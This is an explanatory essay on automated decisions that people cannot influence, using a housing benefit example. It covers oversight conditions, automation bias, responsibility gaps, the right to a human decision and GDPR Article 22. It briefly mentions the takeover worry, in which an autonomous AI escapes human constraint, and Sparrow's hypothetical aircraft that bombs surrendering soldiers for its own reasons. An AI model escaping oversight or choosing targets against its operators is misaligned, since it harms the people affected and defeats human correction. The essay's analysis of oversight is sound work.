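# Automated decisions that humans cannot influence, and whether they call for special scrutiny

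## What does it mean that a human cannot influence an automated decision?

An automated decision is an outcome, affecting a person or the world, that a machine produces by applying fixed rules or a model learned from data. Governments and companies use automated decisions to award or refuse benefits, grade exams, sort job-seekers and grant credit, and armed forces use them to identify possible targets. In some of these systems, the people in charge cannot shape a decision, check it in time or reverse it. One view holds that such systems call for special scrutiny, meaning closer examination than other software receives of whether, where and on what conditions anyone may use them. That view is hard to assess without first defining "cannot influence", because people can be powerless over a decision in several different ways, including some in which they click "approve" themselves.

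An automated decision does not have to involve AI. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, includes systems that only follow predefined rules or programmed logic. A formula that stops a payment when income passes a threshold qualifies.

One party to an automated decision may be able to influence it when the others cannot. Suppose a council uses software to decide applications for housing benefit, which helps people on low incomes pay their rent, and a tenant is refused. The council is the operator, meaning the person or organisation that runs the system. The firm that wrote the software is the developer, and the tenant is the person affected by the decision. (The EU's AI Act calls the operator the "deployer" and the developer the "provider".)

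### In, on and out of the loop

In a simple case, a council clerk reads an application, judges which income counts, adds it up with a calculator, and refuses the application. This is not an automated decision, because the calculator only does the sum and the clerk makes the refusal. The clerk can change any part of the decision before the letter goes out and can reopen it afterwards, and the council can change its policy for later applicants.

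Suppose the council then buys a program that reads the application and proposes a refusal. The program has a human in the loop, meaning that no decision takes effect until a person, here a benefits officer, approves it. The officer can still block this refusal, but changing how the program arrives at its proposals probably requires the council and the developer to act together.

A year later, to save time, the council lets the program send out each refusal at five o'clock unless an officer stops it. The officer is now a human on the loop, which means that the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that this changes the officer's role in kind, even though the screen may look the same. A person in the loop is a gate, because the process yields no decision without their contribution, while a person on the loop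 is a switch, able to redirect a process that runs without them. If the officer goes home sick, the tenant waits under the old arrangement, but under the new one she gets a refusal that nobody has read. Baum and Laux point out that a standard scale of automation, which Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000, treats this change as just another increment, from a computer that acts if the human approves (level 5) to one that allows the human a limited time to veto (level 6).

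Next the council makes the service instant, so a refusal takes effect a second after the tenant submits the form. Humans are now out of the loop, because no one can step in before the decision takes effect. They can still exert some influence before or after the decision. An officer can reopen the case if the tenant complains, and the council can read the monthly figures and adjust the income threshold. Baum and Laux count such people as on the loop too, in an "asynchronous" mode (reviewing afterwards and correcting future cases) or an "anticipatory" one (setting limits in advance and revising them). In the narrower usage, a person who can only correct a decision later is out of the loop for that case, even if they can influence future ones.

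In the last arrangement, even that is gone. The case system has no function for reopening a refusal. The thresholds are in code that the council has no right to alter, and the developer has stopped maintaining the product. The whole payment run depends on the system, so switching it off would stop everybody's rent money. Short of a court order, nobody can change this refusal or the next one. This is a strong form of loss of human control, in which the operators of a deployed system can no longer steer, stop or correct its decisions.

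These labels are not used consistently. *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) uses "human in the loop" for a person who supervises an automated process and handles the exceptions. It cites the engineer Thomas Sheridan's account of "supervisory control", in which people intermittently program a computer that itself runs the process. Many of those supervisors would be on the loop under the gate-and-switch test. The label also depends on which decision is being described. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that asks for confirmation before changing lanes, chooses its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene. Similarly, if the benefits officer approves each refusal but another program has already fixed the tenant's income from tax records, the officer is in the loop for the refusal but out of the loop for the income figure that determines it.

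### What a person needs in order to have influence

Giving a person a role in the process is therefore not enough. Human oversight means monitoring a system in use, judging its outputs and being able to intervene. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take its main purpose to be reducing risk, and from this they derive four conditions for it to work. A person can reliably avert a risk only if some available action would avert it, they know about the risk and the action, they can carry the action out, and they want to.

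The first, which they call causal power, means that the person can establish a sufficient causal connection to the relevant part of the world. Watching does not give someone this power, and neither does a "pseudo-option", such as a stop button that has no effect or an office that disregards whatever the reviewer enters. But an unattractive option is still a real one. A button that halts an entire production line gives its owner causal power even if there is seldom a good reason to press it.

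Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, though not necessarily everything, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong, and what an intervention would do. Self-control means that the person can choose any of the courses open to them and follow through. People can lose it when they are exhausted or when the job is so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. The EDPS describes an example, though under a different heading. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver, who was supposed to be supervising the car, was watching a television show on her phone.

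The fourth condition, fitting intentions, requires that the person intend to reduce the risk while giving due weight to other people's interests. Sterz and colleagues describe a racist who oversees a university admission system and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. That person has power, knowledge and self-control, but their oversight is worse than none. Designers can do little about ill will, but *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that motivating and satisfying work makes suitable intentions more likely.

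Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility, so effective oversight consists of moral responsibility and fitting intentions. Awkwardly, this implies that a benefits officer who approves refusals without the power or the knowledge to do otherwise is not responsible for them, even if the officer's name is on the letter. People in that position seem to sense this. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports that participants in an oversight task that ended in a drone crash felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to the crash, when they had had no meaningful choice. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn that organisations can create an illusion of human control by giving people the responsibility for preventing harm but not the agency to do it.

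The conditions come in degrees, and words like "sufficient" are vague on purpose, since a factory robot and an admissions tool demand different things of their overseers. Sterz and colleagues leave open how much is enough in a given setting. So the account is good for finding out what is missing and much less good for certifying that nothing is. (The debate on autonomous weapons has a standard of its own, "meaningful human control", which likewise asks for enough understanding, time and power.)

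### Five ways to lose influence

Humans most clearly lack influence when the process has **no step for a person**, as in the instant refusal. The officer has no way to affect the decision at hand, and more training or goodwill would not change that.

A process can include human review but allow **too little time** for it. If an officer has 300 refusals to approve in a seven-hour day, each gets 84 seconds. That may be enough to check that a name matches a file, but it is surely not enough to work out whether a lodger's rent counts as income. Sterz and colleagues treat time pressure mainly as a threat to epistemic access, because the person cannot take in what they need to know. In extreme cases it also removes causal power, because nobody can press the button if the chance to override the machine's output (to replace or cancel it) lasts a split second.

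With **too little information**, the officer has all afternoon to decide, but the screen shows only "refuse" and a score, with no income figure. Epistemic access fails again, and more time would not help. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, whom the EDPS quotes, described a deeper version of this problem in 1983. She observed that organisations install automatic control because it does the job better than a person, and then ask a person to check that it is working. She thought the human monitor had "an impossible task", at least where the check meant following the computer's reasoning in real time.

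An officer may also see that the refusal is wrong but have **no authority to overrule it**. The EDPS gives the example of Poland, where public employment services used a program between 2014 and 2019 that sorted job-seekers into three categories, each with different support. Advisers were formally allowed to override the category, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers also discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

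It is less obvious which condition fails there. If the office discards the override, the officer has a pseudo-option and lacks causal power. If the override works but a manager will ask unpleasant questions about it, the officer has causal power, but the pressure acts on their intentions. Sterz and colleagues similarly note that people who must file a report each time they overrule the system may stop overruling it. When the EDPS restates the four conditions, it changes the third to "agency" and includes the ability to override in it. That requirement is reasonable, but Sterz and colleagues' third condition, self-control, concerns the person's own attention and capacity to act, which an officer under orders can still have.

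Finally, people may have **no means of changing the system itself**. If a program treats a one-off back payment as regular income, an officer with time, information and authority can overturn every refusal that results, but the program will keep producing them. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, which halts or corrects a single output, from systemic oversight, which recalibrates, retrains or redesigns the system, and compliance oversight, which enforces legal and contractual duties. The officer has causal power in real-time oversight but none in systemic oversight. In 2020, England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

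The five failures do not fully match the conditions, because all five concern how an organisation has arranged the work, while the conditions of self-control and fitting intentions depend partly on the individual. An office can arrange the work well and still have an officer who is half asleep or does not care.

### Automation bias, and what counts as oversight

The officer may also trust the machine too much. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. Research cited by Sterz and colleagues describes people using the output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias is most likely when a system is usually right, because a busy person then has good reason to attend to something else. A long run without bad consequences can also lead to what psychologists call learned carelessness. An officer who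 sees "refuse" before opening the file will tend to notice the facts that fit a refusal, and one remedy Sterz and colleagues mention is to withhold the output until the person has formed a view. People also make the opposite error and override correct outputs. Experiments can measure how often reviewers make each error.

Where the bias is strong enough, the officer rubber-stamps the system's outputs, approving them without examining them. Baum and Laux hold that such a person is in the loop but is not an overseer, and that someone on the loop who actually monitors the system and can intervene may protect the tenant better. The EDPS concludes that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume that the process is automated and safeguard it accordingly. It gives the example of a tool that Durham's police force introduced in 2017 to grade suspects' risk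 of reoffending. Officers frequently followed the tool's recommendations. Frequent agreement is weak evidence of rubber-stamping by itself, however, because officers would also agree often with a tool that was often right. It would be stronger evidence if they agreed just as readily when the tool was wrong.

Two adjectives recur in this area, and the EDPS tries to keep them apart. Oversight is "meaningful" when the person is actively involved, with the power and the position to monitor the system in substance, so that decisions improve and the involvement is no mere formality. It is "effective" when it has a tangible good influence on outcomes, above all by preventing or reducing harm. Roughly, the first looks at what the reviewer is doing and the second at what comes of it. An officer who reads every file with care, is free to differ, and still misses the misclassified back payments is doing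 something meaningful with little effect. The line is not clean, because better decisions appear in both definitions, and Sterz and colleagues treat the two words as synonyms. Their "effective" also differs from the EDPS's: it describes a person who meets the four conditions, where the EDPS asks about results. (Data protection law has a related test, "meaningful human involvement", which asks whether a person really took part in a decision or only signed it.)

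### Control kept at one level and lost at another

The discussion so far has been about whether one officer can change one refusal. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) starts instead from what people want control for. It defines control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. A goal is a state of the world, or a set of states, that someone desires. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens anyway, or a fair lottery, because no method of winning it is reliable.

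Being in control requires four things. A person must be able to set goals and reset them when circumstances change. They need a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. The system must have enough capacity to handle whatever happens in its environment, which the cyberneticist Ross Ashby called requisite variety. And the goals of its parts must not conflict with the goal of the whole. A council that never looks at its complaints fails at sensing, and one that receives a thousand appeals a week but can handle only ten lacks capacity.

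Chin and colleagues define control using a function f(g, s), which is "yes" when g is a plausible goal and s is a system that can reliably achieve it, and "no" otherwise. Someone is in control of g if they have available some s for which f(g, s) is "yes". The answer can differ between g and another goal h, even when h is a sub-goal of g. They therefore hold that someone can lose control at one level and keep it at another, and that any claim about control must specify who has it and at what level. A delivery company that loses a truck, for example, can send a replacement and still deliver on time. But losses at a lower level sometimes cause a loss at a higher one. By their account, the *Titanic* could have stayed afloat with four ruptured compartments, but it sank with five.

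In the benefits office, people can control one level without controlling another. When refusals are instant, no officer controls the outcome of a given application at the time. The council may still control its larger goal, paying eligible tenants within its budget, so long as it monitors the error rate and can adjust the program. It may even have had to give up control of individual outcomes to secure that goal. Chin and colleagues cite Ezio Di Nucci's "control paradox", on which institutions sometimes keep control of strategic goals only by giving up control of lower-level ones. Conversely, officers who approve every refusal by hand, under a rule that none of them can alter, control individual cases but not the policy. In every version, the tenant may have lost control of an important goal, keeping her home.

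Control in this sense does not require good goals. A council that wants to save money by turning away eligible people, and has a program that does so reliably, is fully in control. Human influence over a system protects the people it affects only if those who have the influence want to protect them, which is why there is a condition about fitting intentions.

Most writing on AI instead uses "loss of control" to mean that a capable, autonomous system with its own goals escapes human constraint, perhaps catastrophically, and in the extreme case takes over. Chin and colleagues do not dismiss that worry, but they argue that people can also lose control without a machine gaining it. In their view, disruption of human control is enough, the machine can be far less capable than a human, and such losses have existed for a long time. For example, people lose control when the housing benefit program's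 refusals become impossible to reopen, even though the program has no goals and gains no control.

This definition is wide enough to cover ordinary events. Chin and colleagues list missed trains and lost elections among everyday losses of control, though nobody proposes special scrutiny for missed trains. Their framework is useful for comparing cases by whose goal has failed and whether anyone can recover it. By that measure, the two refusals made without a human in or on the loop are very different. An officer can reopen the instant refusal on Thursday if the tenant knows to complain, but the officer, the council and the developer are all unable to correct the one locked into the case system.

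## Why would the loss of human influence be a reason for closer scrutiny?

A benefits program whose refusals nobody can reopen is worse for a tenant than one whose refusals an officer can correct. This alone does not show that the program needed closer examination than other software before the council started using it. The classic early argument for closer scrutiny comes from the mathematician Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines).

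In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (*Science*, 1960), Wiener argued against the common belief that a machine can produce only what its makers put into it, and that they can therefore always interfere with it or change its policy. His counterexample was checkers programs that learned from past games. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such a program could beat its programmer, using tactics the programmer might not have foreseen.

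Wiener thought people might well come to understand automated machines eventually, but too late for the understanding to be of use. One reason is that people react slowly. By the time a driver sees a wall and brakes, the car may already have hit it. People may also lack the information to know that they should act. Wiener compared this to locomotor ataxia, a disorder in which the muscles work but the patient cannot sense the position of their limbs and so cannot stand. The owner of an automated bottle factory could have a working off switch and still go bankrupt, because he learns only from a warehouse of unsaleable bottles that he should have pressed it six months earlier.

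Wiener concluded that people who use a machine they cannot interfere with in time "had better be quite sure" that the purpose they put into it is the one they want, and not "merely a colorful imitation of it". Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. People sometimes give a machine a rule or purpose that differs from what they really want.
2. Usually they find this out from bad results, and then they step in.
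3. With some machines they cannot step in, because the action is too fast or irreversible, or because the information comes too late.
4. A mistake in one of those machines therefore does its damage before anyone can correct it.
5. So people should be surer of such a machine before they start it.

The argument applies even to machines that aren't intelligent, such as the bottle factory, which only follows a fixed program. Wiener thought that learning made the problem worse, because the designer no longer knows many of the steps by which the machine reaches its conclusions.

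Wiener's warning needs two additions before it supports special scrutiny of a housing benefit program. First, the possible damage must be serious enough to justify the effort of checking, as it clearly is for a nuclear launch system but hardly is for a vending machine. Second, the argument must cover cases where the operator and the person affected are different people. Wiener addressed the people using the machine, who in his factory example also bear the loss, but when a council's housing benefit program is wrong, it is the claimant who may lose a home. That is a reason for someone other than the operator to do some of the checking.

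### Errors that nobody stops

The most direct ground for scrutiny is that mistakes pile up. How many depends on four quantities:

wrong decisions that take effect = decisions per week × error rate × share not caught × weeks until someone can stop the system

Suppose the council's program decides 1,000 applications a week and gets 2% of them, or 20, wrong. Its decisions take effect instantly, so nobody catches the errors first. If the council notices the problem within a week and can switch the program off, 20 tenants receive a wrong decision. If that takes 26 weeks, as it did in the bottle factory, 520 tenants do. An officer who caught half the errors before they took effect would reduce that to 260.

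Losing influence makes the last two factors worse. With no step for a person, the share not caught is 100%. With no means of changing or stopping the program, the number of weeks has no upper limit, and the total keeps rising however low the error rate is, so long as it is above zero. (In Australia's Robodebt scheme, a faulty income-averaging rule went on raising false welfare debts for years.)

The number of decisions matters less than it might seem, because forty clerks who each handle 25 applications also get through 1,000 a week. If they got 8% of them wrong, the council would send out 80 wrong decisions a week instead of the program's 20. But some clerks would count a one-off back payment as regular income and others would not, and sooner or later two neighbours would compare letters and notice the difference. The program treats every back payment alike, so its error looks like policy.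 The council can correct the program with a single change to the code, while it would have to retrain the clerks one by one. A program that someone can change may therefore be safer than the clerks. If nobody can change it, it loses that advantage and keeps making the same error.

This count is crude because it treats every error as equally bad and assumes a constant error rate. Stopping the program in week 26 also does nothing for the 520 tenants who already have their letters. Still, the count suggests that a test of accuracy covers only one of the four factors. Someone examining the program should also find out how the council would learn of a fault, who could stop the program, and how long that would take.

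### Who answers for the harm

Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that nobody is to blame for the harm some machines cause. He tied responsibility to knowledge and control, as Sterz and colleagues later did. The operating manual normally determines who has both. The operator is responsible for the results if the machine behaves as the manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible otherwise.

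Machines that continue to learn while in use disrupt this arrangement. Matthias imagined an office tower whose lift system uses reinforcement learning, meaning that it improves by trial and error in the building itself. The system leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings in response to that building's traffic. The delay was not exactly a defect either, since a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will fall, but that proof does not guarantee how long any particular wait will be.

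Putting a supervisor in charge does not always help. Matthias thought supervision was impossible where the machine has better information than the supervisor, or where it handles too many variables too quickly, as when it runs 16 lifts in a 90-floor building. Supervision would also sometimes defeat the machine's purpose. He described a program that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas with no senior pathologist. If an expert were available to check each diagnosis, nobody would need the program.

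The result is a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm but no person had the knowledge and control that blame normally requires. Matthias thought moral practice and the law would have to adapt to this gap. He did not propose banning the machines that cause it, because he thought society could not do without them.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, reached a harsher conclusion about autonomous weapons. He argued that deploying them would be wrong because a just war requires that someone can answer for each death. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered, for reasons of its own, and asked who should be put on trial. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could choose wrong targets, and it has learned from experience since it left them. The commander's orders influenced its choice but did not determine it. The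 machine cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it. Sparrow compared it to a child soldier, who is independent enough to escape the commander's control but not mature enough to bear the blame. Having a human approve every attack would avoid the problem, but he expected this to last only for a time, because combat is speeding up and the enemy can attack the communication links.

Both arguments apply to fewer systems than they first appear to. Sparrow accepted that existing "fire and forget" weapons raise no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons. Matthias held that someone who writes a conventional program line by line can inspect all of it and is rightly to blame for its errors. The housing benefit program is a conventional program of this kind. The council may have no power to alter it, but people wrote its thresholds and other people chose to buy a system they could not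 alter. Operators can therefore lose control of a system without any gap in responsibility.

Some philosophers doubt that the responsibility gap exists anywhere. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard (2020) argues that moral responsibility is a flexible practice that can take in new technology. He rejects the assumption that the gap exists, which is shared by pessimists who want a moratorium and optimists who want to bridge the gap.

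In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Königs (2022) accepts that responsibility gaps may occur but doubts that they matter. He describes an engineer who builds a highly autonomous vehicle that she knows she cannot control or predict once it sets off. She makes no effort to reduce the risks, and the vehicle injures bystanders. She is plainly to blame for negligence, and the vehicle's autonomy is no excuse. The same goes for people who are reckless or malicious. A gap could arise only when everyone involved had taken due care, and Königs challenges his opponents to give a case in which careful people would escape blame because the machine was autonomous but would deserve blame if it were an ordinary one. Since careless people remain blameworthy, he sees no reason to fear that developers and operators will stop taking care.

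Königs is less persuasive on Sparrow's point about respect for the dead. He suggests that an army could show respect in other ways, such as a monument or a minute's silence, and that the best way is to avoid killing civilians, which might even require autonomous weapons. That last argument is serious, but Sparrow also held that grieving relatives are owed an account of who was responsible and why, which a monument does not provide.

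Champagne (2025), in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, replies that nobody can admit a responsibility gap and then shrug, any more than they can admit a calamity and deny that anything bad has happened. He adds that Königs's engineer could not have taken due care over a truly autonomous machine, because its choices would not be traceable to her. However, Champagne means autonomy in a strict sense close to free will, and he says that nobody has yet built a robot that has it. His reply does little to show that there are gaps in benefits offices. (*Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* takes yet another position, that some gaps are welcome.)

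Even if Königs is right, there is still a case for scrutiny. The engineer in his example is at fault because she did not look into the risks before releasing something she would be unable to control afterwards. Taking due care with such a machine largely means examining it before its release, as Wiener recommended.

People can also blame the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. The reactor's cooling system failed, a relief valve jammed open, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no gauge that directly showed the water level in the steam generator tank. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made things much worse. More than a third of the core melted. Two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily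 on human error. Elish does not deny that the operators made mistakes, but she points out that managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe and that the control room gave its staff misleading information.

She calls people in this position a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but here the person protects the technology's reputation by taking the blame for a system they barely controlled. Her other examples include the safety driver in the fatal Uber crash in Arizona, who faced possible manslaughter charges. This can happen even with automation that doesn't learn, like the plant's in 1979.

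We can spot some of these jobs in advance. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, model the person as someone the program consults, and count a question as "real" only if different answers can lead to different outputs. A driver who can only accept or reject the single route a navigation program offers never gets a real question. Chiodo and colleagues call this trivial monitoring, although they accept that the power to halt a process can be vital for safety. A driver who picks from a list of routes gets one real question, at the end, while one who plans the trip with the program step by step gets many. Having many questions makes the result easier to explain but makes it harder to say whose decision it was, a trade-off Chiodo and colleagues regard as unavoidable.

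By this test, a benefits officer who can block a refusal but cannot substitute a different decision is a trivial monitor, even though the officer's name is on the letter. Adding such an officer can make matters worse. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, cite the researcher Ben Green's criticism that human oversight policies create a loophole that lets agencies adopt flawed algorithms and then avoid accountability for the harm. Reviewers concerned about lost human influence should therefore examine the officer's job as well as the software, and establish what the officer could have done differently.

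### The claim to be heard

The tenant may care less about who is to blame than about finding someone who will listen. She wants to know why the council refused her, and to explain to someone who can change the result that the large payment in March was a one-off, which is information the program does not have. If the council cannot reopen refusals, she has a complaint even when the refusal is correct, because she never had the chance to show that it was wrong. *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* (Coeckelbergh, 2019) bases the demand for explanations on the similar idea that being responsible includes answering to the person one's actions affect.

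Many governments have endorsed a "right to a human decision", which generally means that a person with final authority can review an algorithm's important decisions. *The right to human decision*, a 2026 conference paper, lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay among those whose AI guidelines contain such a right.

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the legal scholar Aziz Huq (2020) concludes that none of four possible justifications supports a general right to a human decision: accuracy across the population, people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, the state's duty to reason about individuals, and harmful side effects for others. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* summarises his alternative as a right to better decisions, whether humans or machines make them. This alternative is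 attractive because real officials can be careless, give stock reasons and refuse to listen, and a tenant gains little from a right to be rejected by such an official.

In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) criticise the argument that machines make better decisions because human judgment is flawed. They say that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations, which this argument leaves out. Perhaps the tenant missed a deadline because her child was in hospital. An officer can see why that matters even if no rule mentions it. The strength of this objection depends on what machines can do, and a current language model could read her letter and propose an exception.

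Huq's right to better decisions on average does not give people a way to contest a particular decision. If a program is right about 98 tenants in 100, and a regulator confirms this, the other two still need a way to show that they are the exceptions. Letting people contest decisions also takes little effort as a way to find errors, because the person affected has both the facts and a strong motive to complain. The two rights are compatible, and a council that took Huq's right seriously would probably also want a right to contest.

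A plan in Nevada shows how hard it can be to say whether a claimant has been heard. According to *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), an article on the Australian public law blog AUSPUBLAW, the state wanted an AI tool to read hearing transcripts and evidence in unemployment benefit cases and recommend whether to approve, deny or modify the claim. The state aimed to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. A human referee would sign the ruling or, if they disagreed with it, revise it. If they revised it, the state's employment department would investigate the discrepancy.

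A claimant under this plan gets a hearing, written reasons and a human signature. But if the referee spends only five minutes on the ruling, the reasons may not come from any person's thinking about the case, and a referee who disagrees with the tool creates extra work for everyone. Someone who cares only about correct outcomes need not object if the tool is accurate. For Coeckelbergh, though, it matters whether the referee could explain and defend the ruling if the claimant asked.

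People's claim to be heard about decisions that affect them is a reason to give them a working appeal to someone with the time and power to change the result. It does not usually require a person to make the first decision, but it does when an appeal would come too late, as it would after an eviction or an air strike.

### What if the machine is more accurate than its reviewers?

One objection is that human influence can do harm. If a machine is more accurate than the people who check it, the tenant may be better off if they don't change its decision.

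Whether review helps depends on three numbers. Let e be the share of the machine's outputs that are wrong, c the share of those errors that a reviewer catches and corrects, and f the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overrides. Without review, the error rate is e. With review, the errors that slip through amount to e × (1 − c), and the reviewer adds new ones amounting to (1 − e) × f. The total falls only if

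e × c > (1 − e) × f

Suppose that reviewers catch half of all errors (c = 50%) and wrongly override one correct output in fifty (f = 2%). For 10,000 decisions, the results are:

| | Machine wrong 2% of the time | Machine wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 200 | 1,000 |
| Errors the reviewers catch | 100 | 500 |
| Correct decisions they spoil | 196 | 180 |
| Errors after review | 296 | 680 |

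The same reviewers, with the same skill, improve the results of the less accurate machine but worsen those of the more accurate one. Review breaks even when the machine's error rate is e = f/(c + f), or about 3.8% here. Below that rate, reviewers have too few errors to find and too many correct decisions to spoil. These values are illustrative, but the pattern fits a large review of experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues. Wilson and colleagues report that the review found that combining people with AI reduced performance where the AI was better than the people, and improved it where the AI was not.

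The objection is sound if an error that reviewers cause is as harmful as one they prevent, and anyone who wants a human to approve every decision has to answer it. But at an error rate of 2%, the reviewers prevent 100 errors and cause 196, so review is still worthwhile if each error they prevent is more than about twice as harmful as each one they cause. That could easily be true if they mostly prevent wrongful refusals, which can make people lose their homes, and mostly cause overpayments, which the council can recover.

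Reviewers also don't have to check every decision. Suppose half of the 200 errors fall within 1,000 unusual cases, such as those with lodgers or back payments. Reviewers who check only these cases catch 50 errors and wrongly change 18 of the 900 correct decisions (2%). That leaves 168 errors, fewer than with full review or with none. Appeals also focus review on likely errors, to the extent that tenants who were wrongly refused complain more often than those who were correctly refused. Checking a random sample to monitor the program adds no errors if the reviewer doesn't change individual results.

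The objection also assumes that the error rate is known. Someone has to measure it on the people the program now decides about, and notice when it changes. If a new housing law raised the error rate from 2% to 10% overnight, the council would lose its reason for leaving the program alone, and it would need someone able to find that out. In that sense, the objection supports scrutiny. It counts against having people routinely approve an accurate machine's outputs, but it doesn't weaken the case for testing the machine beforehand, monitoring it, hearing appeals and being able to switch it off.

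### Scrutiny, prohibition and human offices

Some of these arguments would justify a ban if they succeeded. Sparrow's argument would rule out truly autonomous weapons, however accurate they were, but it assumes both that nobody is responsible for what the weapons do and that this makes using them unjust. Königs gives good reasons to doubt at least the second assumption. A right to have a human make the initial decision, rather than only hear an appeal, would prohibit machines from deciding alone wherever it applied. The moral crumple zone, however, is a reason to give operators real power or to stop pretending that they have it, and either can be done without getting rid of the machine.

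Uncorrected error usually calls for scrutiny, but it can support a ban when scrutiny cannot deliver the assurance that Wiener asked for. In his example, nobody could train a learning machine for nuclear war on real experience, because getting enough of it would probably wipe out humanity. The programmers would have to use war games instead, and if the rules for winning differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival. No test short of a real war would settle whether they differed. If the harm is irreversible and no adequate test exists, the sensible conclusion from Wiener's premises is to leave the machine off.

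Most of this applies to human bureaucracies too. Forty officers who follow a rulebook that none of them may alter will repeat its errors as long as it is in force. Königs notes that responsibility is also lost when many people contribute to an outcome, even without autonomous machines. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. A junior clerk can be blamed for a bad policy they had no power to change, and a person who replies with a form letter can ignore an objection as completely as a program can. Anyone who demands closer scrutiny of the benefits program on these grounds should also demand it of an equally unaccountable office.

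A program can issue a thousand wrong refusals before anybody reads one, whereas an officer typing them may notice after a few that surprisingly many tenants appear to have had a sudden rise in income. Officers can also bend a rule or refuse to apply it, for better or worse. These differences are reasons to scrutinize automated systems more closely in general, but they vary greatly between systems. If the council monitors a program, can stop it within an hour and will reopen its decisions on request, the program may need less scrutiny than the office it replaced.

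## When does the law count a decision as made without a human?

European Union law has two tests for the human role in an automated decision, and an organisation can pass one while failing the other. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, restricts decisions about people that are "based solely on automated processing". The test is roughly whether a person took part in the decision. Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, requires that people be able to oversee certain AI systems in use, which is roughly a test of whether a person could have intervened.

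### From France in 1978 to Article 22

France's data protection law of January 1978 barred judges from using an automated profile of a person as a basis for a decision that assessed that person's behaviour. Public authorities and companies could use such a profile, but not as the *sole* basis for the decision. The law also let people find out and contest the reasoning behind automated results that an organisation used against them.

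Article 15 of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive gave people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing that evaluated such things as their creditworthiness or performance at work. The GDPR replaced the Directive and moved the rule to Article 22. It allowed people to consent to a fully automated decision and gave them an explicit right to have a human intervene in many of the automated decisions that the law allows. The GDPR kept the word "solely", and many later disputes are about its meaning, because an organisation can try to escape the rule by putting a person somewhere in the process.

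### What Article 22 covers

The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects on the person or affects them "similarly significantly".

The GDPR does not define "decision", and the Court read the word broadly. It relied on recital 71, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, which gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), a body of national regulators separate from the EDPS, goes further in its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), which concern the EU's Digital Services Act for online platforms. It says that even a recommender system's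 choice of what to show someone may be a decision, notably when it can have serious consequences for them.

The condition about effects excludes trivial decisions. In 2018 guidelines that the EDPB later endorsed, the EU's data protection regulators gave the denial of housing benefit as an example of a legal effect. The decision to refuse the tenant would therefore qualify if her council were in an EU country, but the UK now has its own rules. The regulators consider an effect "similarly significant" if it can seriously alter someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, if it can last a long time, or if it can shut them out of something. Refusing someone credit or a job can have such an effect.

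The CJEU held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, although it is worded as a right, so an organisation can breach it even if nobody complains. This matters for a tenant who doesn't know that a program refused her, because she wouldn't know to invoke a right.

There are three exceptions. An organisation may let a machine decide alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's rights, or if the person has explicitly consented. The regulators interpret "necessary" narrowly, but they accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one job may need software to sift out the irrelevant ones. Further limits apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

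An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must still, at a minimum, let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law instead, Article 22 leaves that law to set the safeguards, but the CJEU held in SCHUFA that they must include at least these three.

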